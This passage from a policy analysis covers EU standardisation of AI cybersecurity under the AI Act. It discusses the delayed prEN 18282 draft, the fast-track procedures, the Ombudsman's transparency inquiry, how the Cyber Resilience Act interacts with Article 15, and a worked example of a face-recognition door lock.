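| March 2026 | The project reaches the final draft stage | |
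| May 2026 | | The public enquiry opens |
| June 2026 | SC 27 issues the final draft | |
| October 2026 | ISO and IEC publish the standard | |
| January 2027 | | Planned publication |

According to CEN-CENELEC, the European draft was due to enter enquiry on 27 August 2025 but entered it on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late. Its planned publication date, 12 January 2027, is less than seven weeks before the Commission's request expires.

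That date is plausible because it falls 250 days after the enquiry opened, and EN 18286, the quality management standard, took 255 days from enquiry to adoption. But if the cybersecurity standard were delayed by another eight months, it would come out in September 2027, probably too late to be cited before the first high-risk requirements apply on 2 December.

The enquiry went to the national members of CEN and CENELEC in 34 countries, including non-EU countries such as the United Kingdom and Türkiye. In Germany, DIN (2026) took public comments until 15 July 2026. CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have announced the result of the vote or published the comments. The standard was still unfinished in late October, according to the European Parliament's timeline.

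### Faster procedures and the objection to them

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the AI standards, which they wanted ready by the last quarter of 2026. A standard that passed its enquiry vote could be published without a separate formal vote. Small groups of experts already active in JTC 21 could also finish the most delayed drafts before returning them to the working groups.

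The objection is that this weakens consensus, which gives a standard much of its authority. A small group can settle a disputed point before most experts have seen it, and consumer groups and small companies are the least likely to be represented in that group. Without a formal vote, national members also cannot reject the final text if the committee has ignored their comments.

The first part of the objection is weaker than it looks, because the working group and the national members still see the text afterwards. The second part is serious when a draft needs large changes after the enquiry. Rewriting Principle 3 or adding proper acceptance criteria to prEN 18282 would improve the standard, but JTC 21 could then publish requirements on which no country had voted. Changes of that size would justify another eight-week vote, even with the deadlines so close.

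### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The European Ombudsman's inquiry into how these standards are made began with a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy. The group argued that a few large companies dominate the work, and wanted the European Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes of their meetings. In its reply, the Commission described standardisation as a private, market-driven activity based on consensus. When the group had asked for these documents earlier, Commission staff said they did not receive minutes directly and held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

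The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026) and accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies to account and subjects finished standards to a meaningful review. For the AI Act, the Commission's own staff do this review.

She nevertheless suggested several ways to increase openness, and encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to adopt them. Her office announced this on 27 November under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The suggestions do not bind CEN and CENELEC, and came less than seven weeks before the planned publication of the cybersecurity standard.

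The history of prEN 18282 supports her concern. Outsiders know about Van der Veer's part in both projects because he has talked about it openly, but they have no similar way to learn what other experts contributed or whom they work for. Published minutes would also show what became of work item JT021030.

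## Conventional cybersecurity, JTC 13 and the Cyber Resilience Act

prEN 18282 covers only attacks that are specific to AI, but an attacker can often do the same damage without one. Instead of copying a face-recognition model through its answers, he can break into the server that stores it, if that server runs unpatched software. He can then download the file, or replace it with a version that recognises him as somebody else.

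According to a note in the European draft, risks can arise from weaknesses in an AI system's "supporting infrastructure". But CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), the draft's free sample, leaves defences against break-ins to ordinary IT security standards and established practice.

This is awkward because Article 15(5) does not limit the duty to AI-specific attacks. Its first sentence concerns anyone who exploits a system's vulnerabilities, which can include an unpatched server. In item 2.8 of Annex II of its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), the European Commission asks for standards that "comprehensively cover all elements" of Article 15(5). But in the same request it tells the drafters to focus primarily on the hazards specific to high-risk AI, and it permits partial coverage. JTC 21 can therefore leave out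 conventional cybersecurity, but the presumption of conformity will then not cover it.

### What JTC 13 does

JTC 13 handles much of the conventional cybersecurity work. It adopts SC 27's general security standards as European standards, as it did with ISO/IEC 27001, and this work continues. CENELEC's January 2026 list included EN ISO/IEC 19896-2, on the skills laboratory staff need to test security products (CENELEC, 2026), and its March list included EN ISO/IEC 29146, on managing who has access to what (CENELEC, 2026). Neither list names the responsible committee, but both subjects fall within JTC 13's field.

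The March list also contains EN ISO/IEC 42001, so Europe has adopted the international management standard for AI, although JTC 21 wrote a separate one for the AI Act.

JTC 13's other large task is to write new European standards for the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA). According to iTeh Standards' *Special Working Group on Cyber Resilience Act*, JTC 13's working group 9 is responsible for the first 15 items of M/606, the Commission's request under that law. These are the horizontal standards, which apply to all kinds of product.

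JTC 13 does not appear to have its own AI security project. It contributes through JTC 21's working group 5, whose official title, according to DIN, begins with "Joint standardization". Hallensleben (2025), who chaired JTC 21 at the time, described the group in *Harmonised standards for the AI Act in the European and OECD context* as working with JTC 13, ENISA and ETSI, the third European standards organisation. But the foreword of prEN 18282 lists only JTC 21 and its working group as authors, so JTC 13 seems to contribute to the text but not co-own it.

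### Why an EN ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is not enough

An EN ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is not enough to satisfy the conventional cybersecurity part of Article 15(5), because the certificate covers an organisation rather than the AI system that the article concerns.

To obtain the certificate, a company shows an auditor that it identifies risks to its information, decides how to treat them and reviews those decisions. The company chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers and how much risk it will accept. It could certify the department that runs its servers and leave out the team that trains its models. Even if the certificate covers both, the auditor examines how the company manages security and does not attack the model, so a certified company can still sell a face-recognition system that someone wearing patterned glasses can fool.

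The certificate can still support a provider's claim that few employees can change the training data and that the company would notice if one of them did. An annex to the European draft recommends that providers include AI in their information security management system, but the annex is informative, so a provider can comply with the standard without doing this.

### Item 2.8 and Annex I of the CRA

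The CRA covers products rather than organisations, so it fits Article 15(5) better. In item 2.8 of its request, the Commission tells CEN and CENELEC to take "due account" of the essential requirements in the CRA's Annex I when they write the AI cybersecurity standard.

Part I of that annex, as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, begins with a general duty to ensure cybersecurity appropriate to the risks. It then lists 13 properties that a product must have where they apply. For example, a product must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale, be secure in its default settings, and protect stored data against unauthorised changes. Part II contains eight duties on handling vulnerabilities, such as listing the product's software components, testing it regularly and issuing security updates.

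Taking "due account" of these requirements probably means that JTC 21 must avoid contradicting them and explain how its own requirements fit with them, since many manufacturers will have to meet both. It does not have to copy them. JTC 21 left most of Annex I's subject matter outside its draft's scope. This is defensible for products the CRA covers, because the CRA's own standards will deal with what the draft leaves out, but it is harder to defend for AI systems that the CRA does not cover.

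### When the CRA satisfies Article 15

Article 12 of the CRA connects the two laws. A high-risk AI system that is also a product within the CRA's scope counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if three conditions hold:

- The product meets the requirements in Part I of Annex I.
- The manufacturer's processes meet those in Part II.
- The EU declaration of conformity, which the manufacturer issues under the CRA, demonstrates the level of cybersecurity protection that Article 15 requires.

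The rule does not cover accuracy and robustness. A lock that nobody can hack may still mistake one sister for another, and its provider has to address that separately.

It is less obvious whether the rule covers AI-specific attacks, because Annex I mentions neither data poisoning nor adversarial examples. Its duty to protect stored data would cover a burglar who alters training records, but not the man who fools the system with patterned glasses, since he alters no stored data. The general duty to provide security appropriate to the risks can cover him. Under recital 51, which supports this reading, the manufacturer's risk assessment should consider "AI specific vulnerabilities such as data poisoning or adversarial attacks" and, where relevant, risks to fundamental rights.

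Under the third condition too, a manufacturer that has dealt only with passwords, encryption and updates has not demonstrated the protection that Article 15 requires. Article 12 therefore covers AI-specific attacks only for a manufacturer that has defended against them. It reduces paperwork, since one declaration and one risk assessment can serve both laws, but does little to reduce the engineering work.

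It is unclear how a declaration can "demonstrate" anything. Under Annex V of the CRA, it is a short document that identifies the product, states that it conforms, and lists the standards used and any notified body involved. The evidence belongs in the technical documentation. The natural solution would be for manufacturers to list a cited AI cybersecurity standard in the declaration, which is another reason they need prEN 18282.

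The Commission could clear this up. In April 2026, Product Compliance Institute's *Draft Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act* reported that later guidance might cover how the Cyber Resilience Act interacts with the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, its July 2026 guidance dealt mainly with other topics, such as open-source software and support periods, but more may follow.

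### Who assesses the product, and which systems benefit

A product covered by both laws generally goes through the AI Act's assessment procedure. A notified body under the AI Act can also check the CRA requirements if the authorities have confirmed that it meets the CRA's conditions for notified bodies.

The exception concerns products that the CRA classes as important or critical and whose providers do their own assessment under the AI Act. If the CRA requires a stricter procedure for such a product, that procedure applies to its cybersecurity, and self-assessment is still enough for everything else. Firewalls and other important products in class II always need an outside assessment. Class I products, such as browsers and smart door locks, need one only if the manufacturer has not fully applied suitable harmonised standards, common specifications or a certification scheme. Critical products,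 such as smartcards, need a European cybersecurity certificate where the Commission has made one compulsory, and otherwise follow the same procedures as class II.

Article 12 of the CRA does not apply to many high-risk systems because they are not products under that law. A bank that builds a credit-scoring model for its own use is not selling a product, and a recruitment tool that customers reach only through a website is probably outside the law too. No harmonised standard covers conventional cybersecurity for these systems, and it is not clear that one is coming.

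Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act applies only from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's first high-risk requirements start to apply.

### The first CRA standards

CEN and CENELEC published EN 40000-1-2, the first standard for the CRA, on 18 November 2026. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* describes it as generic principles for managing a product's security from design to disposal. CEN-CENELEC presented it together with a vocabulary, EN 40000-1-1. More than 30 CRA standards are in preparation. Like the AI Act's standards, EN 40000-1-2 needs citation before it has legal effect.

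JTC 13's October 2025 draft of the standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements* (2025), normatively references only two other CRA drafts, on vocabulary and on handling vulnerabilities. It does not require manufacturers to apply any SC 27 text. Its steps for managing risk resemble those in ISO/IEC 27005, SC 27's risk standard, but ISO's general risk standard has much the same steps, so the resemblance is weak evidence that JTC 13 drew on SC 27's work. Even JTC 13, SC 27's European counterpart, thus preferred to write its own requirements when it needed a standard for an EU law.

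Unlike ISO/IEC 27090, the draft also sets out, for most activities, what information a manufacturer needs, what it must do and produce, and how an assessor can judge the result.

EN 40000-1-2 took just over 13 months from the start of its enquiry to publication. At that pace, prEN 18282 would come out in June 2027, after the Commission's request expires.

ETSI is writing many of the standards for particular products. Poireault (2026) reported in *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* that ETSI had released 17 final drafts in August, including one for smart home security systems, and expected to finish them by December 2026.

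### ETSI's AI security standard

ETSI also has a standard, EN 304 223, that sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. It addresses AI-specific threats such as data poisoning, but also the security of the underlying infrastructure, so it covers some of what prEN 18282 leaves out.

EN 304 223 is a European standard but not a harmonised one under the AI Act, because the Commission addressed its request to CEN and CENELEC alone. The request does not name EN 304 223, but it requires the two organisations to take account of ETSI's work where appropriate, especially on cybersecurity and testing, and to report how they have done so. According to Hallensleben, ETSI contributes to JTC 21 under a form of cooperation called Mode 4. None of the first 47 definitions in prEN 18282 is credited to ETSI, so it is hard to tell how much of ETSI's work JTC 21 has used.

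### A face-recognition door lock

Suppose a company sells a lock for the front doors of apartment buildings, and the lock comes with a phone app and a cloud service. It opens when its camera recognises a tenant.

This lock is probably not a high-risk AI system. The AI Act's category of remote biometric identification leaves out systems that only confirm who someone is in order to let them into a building. But suppose the company adds a function that compares everyone who approaches with photographs of people the landlord has barred. That version identifies people who have not asked to be recognised, so it probably is high-risk. (Data protection law might forbid it, which is a separate question.) The company would then have the following cybersecurity duties:

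| Duty | Legal basis | Standard | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess and manage security risks throughout the lock's life | CRA, Article 13 and Annex I, Part I | EN 40000-1-2 | Published |
| Provide secure default settings, access control, encryption and updates | CRA, Annex I, Part I | ETSI standard for smart home security systems | Final draft |
| List software components and fix vulnerabilities | CRA, Annex I, Part II | JTC 13 standard on vulnerability handling | In preparation |
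| Report an exploited vulnerability within 24 hours | CRA, Article 14 | None needed, as the law sets out the steps | In force since 11 September 2026 |
| Resist poisoned training photographs, deceptive glasses and theft of the model through queries | AI Act, Article 15(5) | prEN 18282 | Draft |
| Protect the cloud server that stores the model | AI Act, Article 15(5), and CRA, Annex I | CRA standards only | Missing under the AI Act |

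The company can close the gap in the last row through Article 12, because the CRA also covers cloud services a product can't work without. If the company secures the server to the CRA's standard, defends the model against the attacks in the row above, and records both in its declaration, it meets the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

The company's choice of assessor depends on which standards exist. Because the lock identifies people remotely, the company needs a notified body under the AI Act until it can apply cited harmonised standards in full. Even then, because smart door locks are important products in class I under the CRA, it could avoid an outside cybersecurity assessment only by applying harmonised CRA standards in full or using one of the accepted alternatives.
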